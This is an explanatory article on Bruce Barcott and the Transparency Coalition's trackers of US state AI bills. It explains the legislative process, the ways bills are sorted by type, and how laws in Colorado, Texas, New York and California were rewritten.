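# Bruce Barcott's Trackers of State AI Legislation in the United States

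## Who makes the trackers and what they contain

Bruce Barcott is an American author, editor and journalist who became editorial lead of the Transparency Coalition, a US nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on artificial intelligence. The coalition tracks state AI bills on its website, mainly through a weekly report during the months when most legislatures sit, lists devoted to one type of bill, and an annual report on new laws. Congress has passed no general law on AI, so most American rule-making on it happens in the states. Each of the fifty legislatures has its own calendar, bill numbers and website, so following the bills in one place saves readers a good deal of work. The coalition also campaigns for many of the bills it tracks, and its staff testify for them in committee.

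### Barcott and the coalition

Barcott came to AI policy from environmental journalism. A native of Everett, Washington, he spent ten years at *Seattle Weekly* as a writer and editor, became a contributing editor of *Outside*, and wrote for *The New York Times Magazine*, *National Geographic* and *Mother Jones*. The Society of Environmental Journalists judged his 2004 *Times* magazine cover story, on the Bush administration's changes to the Clean Air Act, the year's best explanatory reporting. He won a Guggenheim fellowship in 2009. His books include *The Measure of a Mountain* (1997), about Mount Rainier, and *Weed the People* (2015), about legal marijuana, another field in which states moved ahead of the federal government.

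As of November 2025, the Transparency Coalition's *About us* page listed Barcott as editorial lead in a group of six staff and advisers. The title implies that he is in charge of the site's writing, but it doesn't show that he wrote any particular update.

Two technology executives founded the coalition. Rob Eleveld, its chief executive, was a US Navy submarine officer and then ran software and data companies, including Whitepages and its spin-off Ekata, which Mastercard bought in 2021. Jai Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering, worked at Microsoft, AOL and RealNetworks, and founded or helped lead four start-ups. They say they want policy that makes AI developers answerable for what goes into their models and what comes out. In its published principles, the coalition puts children first and also supports copyright holders, who it says should decide whether anyone may use their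 work as data.

The organisation has two legal halves. The Transparency Coalition proper is a 501(c)(3) body under the US tax code, which does research and public education and may lobby only within limits. Its sister, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) body and exists to lobby. When the Transparency Coalition (2025) announced new directors that May, Eleveld sat on both boards and Jaisimha on the Action Fund's. One of the new directors on the educational side was Yoko Miyashita, chief executive of the cannabis website Leafly, whose news podcast Barcott has co-hosted. The legal division is hard to see in the updates, which present the coalition's witnesses at hearings as its own people without mentioning the Action Fund. The coalition was testifying at hearings before the trackers began. In 2024, Jaisimha testified for California's SB 942, an AI transparency bill that the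 governor signed that September (Transparency Coalition, 2024).

### How a state bill moves

Most entries in the trackers consist largely of a bill's position in the legislative process. That process begins when a legislator introduces a bill, which receives a number with a prefix for its chamber (HB or AB for the House or Assembly, SB for the Senate). The bill then goes to a committee, which hears witnesses and votes on whether to let it proceed. Many bills fail at this stage. New Mexico's HB 60, on AI systems that pose a high risk to consumers, cleared its first House committee by 5 votes to 1 in early February 2025, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) of February 10.

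A bill that gets out of committee goes to a vote of the full chamber, usually called the floor vote, and then repeats the process in the other chamber. Virginia's HB 2094 would have put duties on the developers of high-risk AI systems and on deployers, the companies or agencies that use such systems on people. It passed the House of Delegates 51 to 47 on February 4, 2025, and went to the Senate. Nebraska is the exception because its legislature has only one chamber. Bills there (with the prefix LB) go through successive rounds of debate, the second of which is called "Select File".

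If the second chamber changes a bill's text, the two chambers must agree on one version. Hawaii's HB 1782, on safeguards for minors who use AI companions, reached this stage in April 2026, after the Senate passed it with amendments and the House rejected them, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094. In many states, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it by a deadline. For Tennessee's SB 1700, a chatbot safety bill, that deadline fell around May 8, 2026. A law's duties begin to bind on its effective date, which may be long after the governor signs it. Nebraska's governor signed a chatbot law on April 17, 2026, with an effective date of July 1, 2027.

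Many bills stall without being voted down because they miss a deadline or the session ends. Washington's SB 5708, on addictive apps, passed the state Senate in March 2025 but was still in a House committee on April 2, the cutoff for bills from the other chamber. The Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025) of mid-April attributed this to a budget dispute and described the bill as popular in both parties. New Mexico's legislature adjourned on March 22 without a floor vote on HB 60. Some states let unfinished bills carry over. Virginia's lawmakers sent two AI bills to a joint technology committee for study between sessions, intending to take them up in early 2026. California has two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in the first year can often resume in the second.

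California has one further step that comes up often in the updates. Each chamber has an Appropriations Committee, which examines what a bill would cost the state. If the cost exceeds a set threshold, the committee places the bill on its "suspense file" until a single hearing, where the chair reads out the results for the whole file. This hearing takes place in May for bills still in their first chamber and in August for bills in their second. Witnesses do not testify. The committee may pass a bill, pass it with amendments, or keep it in committee, which usually ends its chances for the year, and it need not explain why. A bill listed as "on suspense" is therefore in real danger, even if it has won every vote so far. In May 2025, three AI bills were on suspense with a decision due on May 23, according to the Transparency Coalition's *in the news* index of its stories.

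### The formats, from February 2025 to April 2026

The earliest format was a list of bills that the Transparency Coalition supported. The February 10, 2025 update covered eleven such bills in six states: four in Nebraska, two each in Virginia and Washington, and one each in California, New Mexico and Texas. The coalition described what each bill would do, its status and, in several cases, what coalition staff had done to support it. Steve Wimmer, a technical and policy adviser, had testified in Santa Fe for HB 60, and Jaisimha had testified for both Washington bills.

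The total of eleven includes only two of the four bills described in the Virginia entry, all by the same delegate, because only those two were still moving. It includes all four Nebraska bills, although only LB 172, on computer-generated child pornography, deals directly with AI-made material. The others concern phones in schools, parental consent for social media accounts, and the design of online services. The list is a good guide to the coalition's priorities that winter, but it would be misleading as a survey of AI legislation because it includes bills that are not about AI and leaves out AI bills that the coalition had not taken up.

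A state-by-state review followed in mid-April. It covered fourteen bills, again in six states, with New York replacing Virginia. Seven of the bills were from California, because its legislature was in mid-session while others were closing. The review listed bills that had failed as well as those that had advanced, and it gave adjournment dates for Nebraska and New York. It left out Washington's two transparency bills, HB 1168 and HB 1170, which had been on the February list. The coalition had reported the failure of HB 1168 in a separate story, which blamed the technology lobby and a state budget shortfall.

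The dated *AI Legislative Update* came next. The earliest edition in the Transparency Coalition's index is dated May 2, 2025, and another followed a week later. The coalition's *in the news* index for early summer lists editions for June 13, 20 and 27 and July 3, and it promoted more on the social network Bluesky on July 11, 18 and 25. Its posts there from August to mid-November promoted none, but that is weak evidence that it published none.

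Besides these reports, the coalition built trackers for single topics. The first, which was up by mid-March 2025, covered bills that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. The coalition also sends a monthly newsletter, *AI Spotlight*. On October 30, 2025, the Transparency Coalition (2025) released an annual report covering the 73 AI laws it counted for the year.

The weekly format continued into 2026, judging by other publications that drew on it. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* (2026) cites the coalition's update of April 3, and AI Law Wiki cites the edition of April 24 for nearly every item in its summary of that week. AllMind AI's *AI Legislative Update* (2026) summarizes an "AI Legislative Update" dated March 27 without naming the coalition, but the title and the Friday date suggest it is probably the same publication. The April 24 edition is the latest with a firm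 date. It is unclear whether the coalition kept to the schedule after that, which matters to anyone using the trackers now because the year's largest batch of California bills came later. California's legislature finished its 2026 session around the start of September, and the governor had until September 30 to decide on the bills, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*, a rival newsletter on state AI policy.

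### The update of July 3, 2025

The Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025) of July 3 is an example of the weekly reports. It opens with a one-sentence summary of the week, then covers the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from the federal budget bill. In a statement, Eleveld and Jaisimha thank the two senators who led the effort. The rest of the edition is about California, where legislators were trying to move bills before a recess that began on July 19.

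Seven bills have entries. Each has a heading with the number and a short name, followed by a paragraph or more of text.

| Bill | Sponsor | Subject | Latest step | Next hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 11 | Angelique Ashby | AI-made images under publicity and impersonation law | Passed an Assembly committee after a July 1 hearing | July 8 |
| AB 853 | Buffy Wicks | Labels for AI-generated and authentic content | Passed the Assembly on June 2 | July 15 |
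| AB 412 | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Copyright (title only) | In two Senate committees | None given |
| AB 1064 | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | A standards board for children's AI | Passed the Assembly, 59–12, on June 2 | July 15 |
| SB 243 | Steve Padilla | Reminders to minors that a chatbot is not human | Went to two Assembly committees on June 9 | July 8 |
| SB 833 | Jerry McNerney | Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure | Went to an Assembly committee on June 9 | None given |
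| SB 53 | Scott Wiener | Protection for whistleblowers at AI developers | Passed an Assembly committee, 12–0, on July 1 | None given |

This is useful for someone who wants to attend a hearing or write to a committee. Four of the seven entries give the next date and the committee, and the other three show where the bill is waiting. The entries are not ordered by bill number or hearing date. SB 11 comes first and gets the most space, with quotations from its sponsor and from Wimmer, who had testified for it two days earlier, and a video of the hearing. The entries include no opponents of any of the seven bills.

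The entries give less detail about the substance of the bills. The AB 412 entry omits what the bill would do, although the coalition's February update had explained that developers would have to tell copyright owners when their works were in a training dataset. The SB 53 entry is headed "CalCompute", the name of a proposed public computing cluster, but its text covers only whistleblowers. None of the seven entries gives the penalties for violations or an effective date, and only two give vote counts.

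Changes to a bill's text are even harder to follow. In April the Transparency Coalition wrote that SB 11 would require AI systems to carry a consumer warning about deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings that falsely show a person saying or doing something. The July entry does not mention the warning, and a reader cannot tell whether legislators removed it or the coalition shortened its description. The July description of AB 1064 matches April's almost word for word, but the bill itself may have changed, since California legislators often amend bills between hearings. Bill names also change. AB 412 was the "AI Copyright Transparency Act" in February, the "AI Copyright Act" in April and the "AI Copyright Protection Act" in July. Searching by bill number is safer, at least within one session.

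The July 3 edition does not mention New York. The state's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models, on June 12, and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. The coalition had covered this in June and returned to it in mid-July. A lack of movement does not fully explain the omission, because AB 412 and SB 833 were also waiting that week and both have entries. A reader who started with this edition would not have known that the RAISE Act was pending.

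## How the trackers sort bills by type

The Transparency Coalition sorts its general updates by state. In April 2025 it listed bills on AI auditors, copyright and AI for children together under "California", so a reader who wanted only deepfake bills had to look through every state. It seems to have still sorted by state in 2026, though the evidence is secondhand. AllMind AI's summary of the March 27 edition, which was probably the Transparency Coalition's, gives tallies by state. Washington's governor had signed four of five AI bills, and Utah's had signed eight of nine. The summary also names subjects that came up in more than one state, such as chatbot safety and AI personhood, so the original may also have grouped some bills by topic.

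Topics matter more in the coalition's other formats, most obviously the single-topic trackers. The Transparency Coalition described its 2025 annual report, on release, as combining overviews of the year's main issues with a state-by-state analysis. The coalition's article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, published under Barcott's byline on October 28, 2026, similarly covers one topic, outside audits of AI companies, state by state in Virginia, Illinois and California. The site tags it "AI auditors" and "IVOs" (independent verification organizations), so a reader can find related stories without knowing which states acted.

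The Transparency Coalition's *Five ways states want to regulate AI in 2025* (2025) gives an early list of five types: liability, transparency, comprehensive bills, algorithmic discrimination and "AI safety". The list came from Austin Jenkins, a journalist at Pluribus News, who had counted more than 300 AI bills in 36 states that January. It had no category for chatbots, although by October they were a leading theme of the coalition's annual report. It put deepfakes under "AI safety", a label that elsewhere usually refers to catastrophic accidents or misuse involving the most capable models. The labels are therefore a poor guide to a bill unless the reader also knows what harm it addresses, whom it binds and what it requires of them.

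### What each type of bill does

| Type | Harm | Whom it binds | Usual duty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | False depiction of a real person | People who make or share the material, sometimes websites | Do not make or share it, or take it down | Texas SB 441 |
| Chatbots | Self-harm, or mistaking a machine for a person | Companies that offer the chatbot | Disclose that it is AI and plan for crises | Utah HB 452 |
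| Algorithmic discrimination | Unlawful bias in automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Assess and manage the risk | Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 |
| Transparency and provenance | Hidden origins of content or training data | Mainly developers | Publish information or label content | California SB 942 and AB 2013 |
| Liability | Any injury that AI causes | Developers, sometimes deployers | Answer for the injury in court | California AB 316 |

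Most deepfake laws restrict what individuals may create or distribute. States adopted 64 deepfake laws in 2025 through July 10, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). Of these, 42 addressed sexually explicit material and eight addressed political communications. Fewer deepfake laws put duties on companies. Texas's SB 441, for example, requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

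Chatbot laws apply to the company that provides the chatbot. Utah's HB 452, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2025, covers mental health chatbots. Platforms must tell users that they are talking to a machine, according to the Transparency Coalition's index of stories. The regulatory news service MLex adds that the law restricts advertising in these conversations and gives suppliers an affirmative defense if they create a detailed safeguard policy. An affirmative defense lets a defendant defeat a claim by proving some further fact. HB 452 does not ban these chatbots, but Illinois prohibited unlicensed AI therapy chatbots in August 2025. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* groups both states with Nevada as prohibiting AI from providing therapy independently. That description fits Illinois's law better than it fits HB 452 as MLex describes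 it.

Since then, most of the activity has been on companion chatbots, which hold continuing and often humanlike conversations with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes: disclosure that the user is talking to AI, safeguards for minors, procedures for users in crisis, and a ban on passing the bot off as a licensed professional. Even for this narrow type, it is unclear which laws belong, and counts differ. Their twelve states include New York and California, which acted in 2025, but Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts fourteen states that enacted "companion-chatbot or similar laws" in 2026 alone. Much of the difference is probably due to the inclusion of "similar" laws.

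Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an automated system results in unlawful unequal treatment or effects, on grounds such as race or sex. A typical worry is hiring software that rejects more women than men for no good reason. The Colorado AI Act addressed such decisions by regulating both developers and deployers. Its original version included a duty of care, risk management programs and risk assessments, according to a presentation by the law firm FKKS. Companies would have to do much of this work before anyone had complained of unfair treatment.

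Transparency bills come in two kinds, and the coalition's January 2025 article describes a California model for each. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data. SB 942, which the compliance website AI Law Tracker lists as taking effect on August 2, 2026, aims to let people know when AI has created or altered content. These laws may also affect companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns of issues for companies that use a model in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system looks up documents and feeds them to the model before it answers.

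The coalition has pushed for bills of both kinds in other states. New York's A6578, which resembles AB 2013, would require developers to post the sources or owners of their training data, say whether they bought or licensed it, and disclose whether it contained personal information. Washington's HB 1170, which the governor signed in March 2026, is closer to SB 942. Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors* that the law will require large AI companies to use watermarks or metadata to make content traceable when generative AI has substantially modified it.

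### Liability and the duty-of-care tracker

The Transparency Coalition's duty-of-care tracker covered 11 bills in ten states as of March 12, 2025, according to the coalition's *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025). The tracker page, *2025 AI Duty of Care & Liability Bills* (2025), uses a loose criterion for inclusion, covering state legislation that "touches on" AI, liability and duty of care.

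A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and a person who sues over it normally has to show that the company was careless. Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The coalition's case for the tracked bills rests mostly on product liability. The coalition cites a framework from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, that would place liability largely on developers rather than on the thousands of companies that pay to use their systems. The argument is that developers have a reason to make safer products if they have to pay for injuries. Eleveld compares AI to car brakes and aspirin, which people trust partly because their makers are liable for defects.

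The comparison is reasonable about incentives, but it makes the legal question look more settled than it is. A court can compare a brake with its design, but a chatbot's harmful answer may depend on the developer's training, the deployer's instructions and the user's own questions, so it is hard to divide responsibility among them.

Liability is also an awkward type because it is a legal tool that can apply to almost any harm. California's AB 316, as the Transparency Coalition described it in April 2025, would stop developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the system acted autonomously. As it stood then, SB 813, an audit bill, would have given companies a new defense against injury claims if an approved private body had certified the system. A tracker that includes any bill touching on liability could list both, even though AB 316 would make suing easier and SB 813 would have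 made it harder.

Liability bills increasingly overlap with chatbot bills. California's SB 243 is a companion chatbot law, but it also lets injured people sue (Future of Privacy Forum, *Enacted AI Legislation Chart*, 2026). Hanson (2026) reports in *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* that by April 2026 a citizens group's tracker listed 25 states considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil suits if they failed to protect chatbot users. Someone who looks only at a list of "liability bills" could miss many of these.

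### Bills that fit two types

New York's A6540, the Stop Deepfakes Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, would require AI-made or AI-altered images, video and other media to carry provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made or changed it. Social media platforms would have to preserve that data when users upload a file. The bill addresses deepfakes through a transparency requirement rather than a ban. Its supporters reason that proving which material is authentic is easier than detecting every fake.

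A6540 would use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. The standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. When a camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports the standard saves an image, it records facts such as which tool made the image and whether AI was involved. It also adds a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data. It then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key, which comes with a certificate identifying the signer. A viewer's software can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the record came from that signer and the image has not changed since. If someone later edits the image with compatible software, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, which builds up a history.

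A valid provenance record does not prove that a picture is truthful, since a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. A missing record does not prove much either, because screenshots don't preserve it, many websites strip it from uploads, and a person who wants to deceive can use a generator that never adds it. A6540's rule for social media platforms would help with stripped uploads, but it would do little about people determined to deceive, whom an ordinary deepfake ban is meant to punish.

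In its April 2025 update, the coalition says that Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have adopted the standard, but it abbreviates the standard's name as "CCPA". That abbreviation usually refers to the California Consumer Privacy Act, so a reader who searches for it will probably find that unrelated law instead.

California's SB 11 combines two types in a different way. One part would extend both the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial use of their likeness, and the crime of false impersonation to AI-generated images. These are typical deepfake provisions and apply mainly to whoever misuses someone's face or voice. The other part would place a disclosure duty on companies, requiring developers and deployers to warn users about the laws on harmful deepfakes. The coalition's July entry leaves out this warning. If legislators had dropped it, SB 11 changed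 type under the same number.

Larger bills can fit under nearly every heading. Connecticut's SB 5 runs to 97 pages and covers companion chatbots, automated employment decisions, labels on synthetic content and oversight of the most powerful models, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 21 2026* (2026). Tobey and colleagues correctly count it as a companion bot law, but an employer who relied on that label would overlook its hiring rules.

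### Two other ways of sorting

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, uses much finer categories. *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) divides the bills the group tracked among about twenty headings. Government use accounts for 14.6 percent of the bills, automated decisions and high-risk AI for 11.7, employment for 9.6 and health for 8.8. Chatbots account for only 3.8 percent and liability for 2.5. This list is more useful to a hospital or an employer than the coalition's, because it shows what share of the bills concerns their field. It also has a heading for government use, which the coalition's five categories of January 2025 lack.

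The Forum's chart has no heading for deepfakes, although deepfake laws accounted for 65 of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025, or 48 percent, by MultiState's count. The omission is defensible because the Forum concentrates on duties for private companies, and most deepfake laws regulate individuals. But a reader who assumed the chart covered all state AI legislation would badly misjudge what states enacted that year.

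Even finer headings overlap, because the Forum's list mixes industries, technologies and legal tools. A bill on liability for health chatbots would fit three of them. Titles are not much help in sorting bills. The Forum's chart of enacted laws places Maine's LD 1727, "An Act to Ensure Transparency in Consumer Transactions Involving Artificial Intelligence", under chatbots. The Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) splits bills by provision, with columns for disclosure, age verification, content safety, harm prevention, data protection, and liability and enforcement, so one bill can appear in several columns. But it includes only bills that have passed at least one chamber, so readers get little warning of those still in committee.

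The International Association of Privacy Professionals takes this approach further in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), which checks each bill against twelve duties, such as assessments, labeling and third-party review. It marks eight duties for Colorado's original act and one for AB 2013. A grid like this describes a bill with many parts better than any single label, though it shows little about the harm legislators had in mind.

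The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke limits which bills it tracks before sorting them. Its *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) of April 6 covers bills that could affect private AI developers and deployers. It leaves out bills on deepfakes, sexual material, election interference, government use, insurance, education, and name, image and likeness, among other subjects. Even so, the firm was tracking 300 bills by February 1, about 130 of them carried over from 2025, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026).

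But the exclusions do not entirely fit the firm's purpose. A law like Texas's SB 441 sets a 72-hour deadline for private websites and apps, yet a filter on the word "deepfake" would remove it. Troutman Pepper Locke does follow provenance bills, and reported on March 2 that some had advanced from committees in Utah and New York. Under the firm's stated rules, A6540 would qualify because of its provenance labels, despite having "deepfakes" in its name. SB 11 would probably not qualify, although the warning it proposes would bind developers and deployers.

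Trackers that exclude government use of AI leave out another large group of bills. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* found 223 bills on public-sector governance, nearly twice as many as on consumer protection, the next most common theme. One such law, California's SB 524, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. It matters a great deal to defendants and their lawyers, but a tracker for companies that build or use AI would not include it.

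## How the trackers followed bills in Colorado, Texas, New York and California

Colorado, Texas, New York and California have each passed an AI law that drew national attention, and legislators in each state heavily rewrote the text in the process. The coalition reported votes quickly and often described cuts to bills in detail. It was less reliable about when a law's duties would begin, and its 2024 story on the Colorado AI Act overstated what legislators had removed.

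### Colorado

The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025) notes that the act imposed a duty of care and required risk management programs, impact assessments and transparency for consumers. For example, an employer that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to assess the software for bias and tell applicants about it.

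The day after the bill passed in May 2024, the Transparency Coalition published a critical story, *Is this bill worth signing?* According to the story, the bill had lost nearly all its meaningful transparency protections. Legislators had struck clauses that required developers to describe their training data and disclose any use of synthetic (computer-generated) data. They had also removed the state's 22 district attorneys as enforcers, leaving only the attorney general. And they had deleted the words "and correct" from a defense for companies that discover and correct their own violations, so that, in the coalition's reading, discovery alone would be enough.

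The story was right about enforcement but understated the signed act on the other two points. The act required developers to give deployers high-level summaries of the type of data used in training, along with the system's known limitations. Its defense applied to a company that "discovers and cures" a violation, so the act kept the duty to fix the problem, in different words. The coalition was working from a marked-up copy of the bill, which may explain the mistake. Its story also mentions the duty of reasonable care only for developers, though deployers had the same duty.

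Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but soon asked the legislature to change it, because he feared that it would drive technology companies out of the state. On April 28, 2025, two of the act's original sponsors introduced an amendment, SB 25-318, which failed before the session ended on May 7. Squire Patton Boggs' *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) says the legislature did not consider it in time. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) adds that Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, killed it because few of the groups involved supported it. Two days after the session ended, the Transparency Coalition published its weekly update. The summary line covered bills in California, Texas, Nebraska and New York but did not mention that Colorado's act was still due to take effect unamended.

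Polis then called a special session for August 2025. Legislators introduced at least four competing bills, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Rodriguez's SB 25B-004 would have rewritten the act around disclosure. Two others would have repealed all or nearly all of the act, and another would have limited the act to employment and public safety. The session lasted six days, and more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill. The talks broke down over liability, including whether developers and deployers should share responsibility for harm caused by a system.

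Legislators settled for replacing the contents of SB 25B-004 with a delay of the original act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and Polis signed the bill on August 28, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). A tracker entry on SB 25B-004 from the start of that week would therefore have described a different bill from the one that passed.

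In October, Polis gathered business, technology, civil rights and labor representatives in a working group that met privately. On April 9, 2026, while the group was still negotiating, Elon Musk's AI company xAI filed a lawsuit that put the act in further doubt. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24 to challenge the act's language on algorithmic discrimination.

Accounts of what happened next differ. AI Law Wiki's *Colorado SB 189 AI Compromise 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement on April 27. The Gazette (2026) describes an agreement in which Attorney General Phil Weiser would not enforce the act against xAI for the time being. In return, xAI would not ask for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues, until the state had finished writing rules for the act or its replacement. The Gazette's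 account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and draws on the parties' filing. The agreement protected only xAI, but Weiser also indicated that the state would hold off on enforcement generally until the rules were ready, according to Shapanka (2026).

The working group's proposal became SB 26-189. The House passed it 57 to 6 on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14. It repeals the 2024 act and replaces it with a narrower law about "automated decision-making technology" that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The new law drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the risk management programs and impact assessments. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes the new duties as consumer disclosures, explanations after an unfavorable decision, a right to correct data,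 and meaningful human review. Deployers must keep records of decisions for at least three years.

The new law may be more useful to someone denied a bank loan than the old law's internal paperwork, because it gives them an explanation and a way to challenge mistakes. But it relies much more on people noticing problems after the decision. Companies no longer have to look for bias across all their applicants beforehand, and a single rejected applicant usually can't see such a pattern.

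The new law also requires developers to give deployers information about training materials, according to AI Law Wiki. This is close to what the coalition said in 2024 that it wanted, though disclosure to deployers is less open than public disclosure.

SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general is supposed to finish the rules by the same date, and if he is late, enforcement will probably start late too. As of July 2026, AI Law Tracker still listed "SB 24-205 — Colorado AI Act" with an effective date of January 1, 2027, which is the date for SB 26-189, the bill that replaced it. A company that relied on the listing could have spent months preparing impact assessments that Colorado no longer requires.

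### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) began as a Republican bill with much in common with Colorado's law. Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed it as HB 1709 on December 23, 2024. In its February 10, 2025 update, the Transparency Coalition said that it was backing the bill, that the bill had the highest national profile of any state AI proposal, and that it expected a first hearing later that month. On March 14, Capriglione filed a much weaker version as HB 149.

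The Transparency Coalition rewrote its explainer as *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) to compare the two drafts. The guide is far more thorough than the entries in the coalition's weekly updates.

| Subject | First draft, HB 1709 | March 14 version, HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI systems | The bill's main subject | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to protect consumers | Ban on intentional discrimination only |
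| Impact assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a major change | None |
| Disclosure to consumers | Use of AI, its purpose and the factors in a decision | Use of AI only, and only by government agencies |
| Social scoring (rating people by their behavior or traits) | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery | Ban on systems that produce them | Ban on systems built with the "sole intent" of producing them |
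| Social media platforms | Terms of service must forbid AI uses that break the law | No duty |

The change on discrimination is probably the most important. Under the first draft, a company could have been at fault for failing to check its software for bias. Under the second, the state must prove the company intended to discriminate, and the bill specifies that a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough. Few companies set out to discriminate with software, so the ban would miss most of the cases that worried supporters of the first draft. The coalition made a similar point about the bill's ban on AI that encourages self-harm or crime, where intent would also be very hard to prove.

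The coalition blamed the technology lobby and the change of political mood after President Trump took office in January, but gave no evidence of how much each mattered. An outside analysis, MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0*, also found that the rewrite had removed most duties on private companies. MultiState expected the new version to win over more businesses.

The guide also lists changes that broadened the bill. HB 149 dropped an exemption for small businesses and added a ban on political viewpoint discrimination. The coalition was surprised to find that a consumer's right to appeal harmful AI decisions still applied to private companies. The guide also covers penalties, which the weekly entries tend to omit. They are $10,000 to $12,000 for some violations and $80,000 to $200,000 for more serious ones, with up to $40,000 a day if a violation continues. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of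 the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) gives the same amounts for the law as signed.

The Texas House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on April 23, 2025. The Transparency Coalition's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025), published the next day, gives the vote count and describes two floor amendments. One aimed to stop AI systems from restricting constitutional rights, and the other covered sexually explicit content and child pornography. The story once calls the bill "SB 149", a small slip that would lead anyone searching for that number to a different bill.

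Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (2025). The coalition's guide gives the effective date as September 1, 2025, which was probably the date in the March draft. An editor's note at the top identifies the version the guide covers, but anyone who later mistook the guide for a description of the signed law would have had the date wrong by four months.

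Texas's legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so its first regular chance to revise TRAIGA comes in 2027. Bill filing opened on November 9, 2026, and lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills that day. FOX 4 News tagged its report, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (2026), with artificial intelligence as well as guns, abortion and cannabis, so some of the bills probably concern AI. Republicans controlled both chambers when TRAIGA passed in 2025, but Democrats will run the House when the new session convenes in January, according to Cobler's *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* (2026). A bill to restore the 2024 draft's duties might now pass the House, but it would still have to pass the Republican Senate.

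### New York

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) addresses the risk of serious harm from the most powerful models. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025 as A6453. According to the Transparency Coalition's mid-April update, the bill's main provisions would require large developers to publish a written safety and security protocol, give the attorney general a copy, and review the protocol every year. Developers would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, then publish the auditor's report.

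The final law does not include the yearly audit. The legislature passed the bill in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to change it through a second bill. New York governors often make such agreements when they accept a bill's purpose but not all of its text. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* lists A6453B as signed and notes that the amendments would follow A9449 and its Senate companion, S8828. It marks three duties for the New York law, the same number as for California's SB 53. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup policy group Engine, treats the two states' laws as a shared template and describes mandatory outside audits as a later addition by Illinois.

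A reader who saw the coalition's April description and then a headline about the signing could easily have concluded that New York now requires audits. The description was accurate when the coalition wrote it, but it remains online without a note that the bill's text later changed.

New York bills are also easy to lose track of because the same proposal usually has a different number in each chamber. The coalition uses the Assembly number for the RAISE Act, while AI Law Tracker lists it under the Senate number, S6953B, with an effective date of January 1, 2027. The amendments also have two numbers, A9449 and S8828, and a reader needs one of these along with the original to see the current law.

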